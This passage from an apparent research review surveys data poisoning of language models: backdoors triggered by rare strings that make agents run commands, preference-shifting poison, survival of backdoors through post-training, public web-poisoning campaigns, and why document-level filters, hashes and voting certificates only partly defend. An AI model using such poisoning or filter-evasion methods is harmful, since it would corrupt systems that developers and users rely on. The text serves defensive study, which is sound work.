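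The extra runs are too noisy to show whether the required number stays constant. With the rare string and 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The 20.8% is higher than the rate in any of the three main runs at that size, which used ten times as many poisoned documents.

The results of Graf and colleagues suggest the opposite of those of Hu and colleagues. At a share of 0.1%, pretraining shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences by 19 points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. In the smallest model, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. One possible reason for the difference is that plenty of unpoisoned text compares well-known companies, but none mentions an attacker's secret rule. The experiment covered only three pairs of companies and no model larger than 1.3 billion parameters.

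Whether a backdoor survives post-training probably also depends on whether that training covers the backdoored behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor for harmful requests that needed poison in only 2% of 4,500 refusal examples. Clean DPO on preferences about harmful requests deactivated it. Zhang and colleagues' jailbreaking backdoor also disappeared after safety training, while their gibberish backdoor, which safety training doesn't address, survived. The backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues studied are an exception, since they survived training aimed at the backdoored behaviour.

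### Campaigns to poison the web

Some people now poison web text openly. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Foun­tain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January 2026 that asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages, so that programs collecting training text will pick it up. The data is computer code with subtle mistakes. The organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to an unnamed source, the project's members work for large American AI companies. Landymore notes that nobody yet knows how many sites will take part or how easily developers can filter out the code.

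A Reddit group about poisoning, created the same month, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat false claims from a page it has just retrieved, so this isn't evidence that anyone poisoned a model's training.

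We can infer little about these campaigns from the finding about 250 documents. Correct code in the training data counteracts faulty code that has no trigger, so the faulty code's share of the data is likely to matter more. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this more general kind of damage. It measures how gibberish and unexpected switches into French affect a language model's predictions on clean text, and derives scaling laws that differ between regimes. To look for covert attacks, Carlini and colleagues searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and then served altered images. They found no malicious cases, but their search covered only that method and ended in 2022.

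### Filtering text and tracing its source

Developers already filter web text heavily, mostly to improve its quality. The published filters of Dolma 3 remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. Graf and colleagues point out that such filters evaluate whole documents and aren't designed to find an attacker's paragraph on an otherwise good page. Replacing real comments with poisoned ones reduced a page's chance of passing from 7.2% to 5.5%, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant.

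Zhang and colleagues expect that a filter for improbable text could catch gibberish, but that false claims in fluent English would pass most filters. A filter would have to catch 99.5% of Hu and colleagues' 500,000 documents to cut them to 2,500. In the one run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent still produced the command for 1.4% of requests.

Defenders can check where data came from without having to recognise poison. Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers guard against expired domains by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the data sets they studied now have hashes, and a popular download program can check them. However, harmless changes, such as resizing, also alter the hash. Of 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million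 matched the originals. For Wikipedia, they suggest copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that editors' corrections can be included.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from, but calls poisoning in large language model training an open challenge. A valid signature doesn't prove that the publisher is honest, and most of the web is unsigned.

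Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and flagging text that appears between two visits to the same page. Website owners could also require people to log in before commenting. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments in their sample, so a change to WordPress would have a large effect.

Hu and colleagues doubt that developers can ever guarantee clean data, and think checking what an agent does is more practical. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it can cause harm. The developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, restrict its permissions, or ask a person to approve risky actions. These measures wouldn't help against a model that subtly favours one company, because no single action looks wrong.

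### Why certificates don't yet cover pretraining

Certificates for classifiers don't carry over easily to generated text. A classifier assigns an input to one of a few classes, whereas a language model generates each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and each token affects all the later ones. A certificate for the tenth token is no use if an attacker can change the third. Many different answers are also acceptable, so requiring proof that no word can change may be too strict.

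Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapt voting defences to language generation. They fine-tune a separate model on each part of the data and let the models vote on every token. They certify stability, meaning that the output stays exactly the same, and validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output.

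Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets 12 votes, "I" gets six and "Sure" gets two, and "Sorry" wins ties. An attacker who controls three models can switch three votes from "Sorry" to "I", but this only produces a 9–9 tie, so the word stays the same until the attacker controls a fourth. Making "Sure" win takes six models because it starts with two votes. Stability (the word doesn't change) therefore holds for three changes to the data, and validity (the word doesn't become "Sure") holds for five. For longer outputs, the certificate is the smallest one for any token.

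In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, each on 100 of 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools. The copies then voted on which tool to use. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to alter the result. The copies voted for the correct tool 67% of the time, while the model without fine-tuning chose correctly 40% of the time. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

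The guarantees for conversation were much shorter. With 20 models trained on preferences between answers, and a run-off between the two leading tokens, the certificates covered about the first eight tokens if the attacker could change one example, and about one token if the attacker could change nine. Certificates against a given harmful reply covered more, at 20 to 25 tokens with one change and eight or nine tokens with nine changes. As with images, voting also helped against attacks too large to certify. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preferences, enough to reach all 20 models, the attack's highest success rate was 49% against a single model and 6% against the vote.

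These certificates all assume that the pretrained model is clean. Every voter starts from the same one, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could control every vote. To cover pretraining, the developer would have to pretrain the voters separately. Tolerating 250 changed documents would take at least 500 models, all in agreement. If they shared 100 billion tokens, each would get 200 million, which is enough for a model with only 10 million parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Giving each model its own 100 billion tokens would require 50 trillion tokens and 500 full training runs. The largest model of Hu and colleagues took four and a half days to train on 16 processors, so training 500 of them on the same processors would take more than six years.

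Interval bounds need only one model, but they loosen with each training step, and Hu and colleagues' pretraining runs had more than 120,000 steps. Other bounds assume that honest gradients are similar, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that people who write on the web disagree too much for this to hold.

Even with unlimited computing power, the developer would still not know how many poisoned documents to defend against, and the experiments don't establish one safe number. Attacks that made a model produce gibberish began to work somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. Attacks that made it run a command needed more, and the number varied with the trigger, the size of the model and apparently chance.

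Wang and Feizi proposed limiting when an attack could have happened instead of how large it could be, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone who buys an expired domain can replace material that a data set listed years earlier, and the replacement will keep the old date unless the maintainer also recorded a hash of the original.
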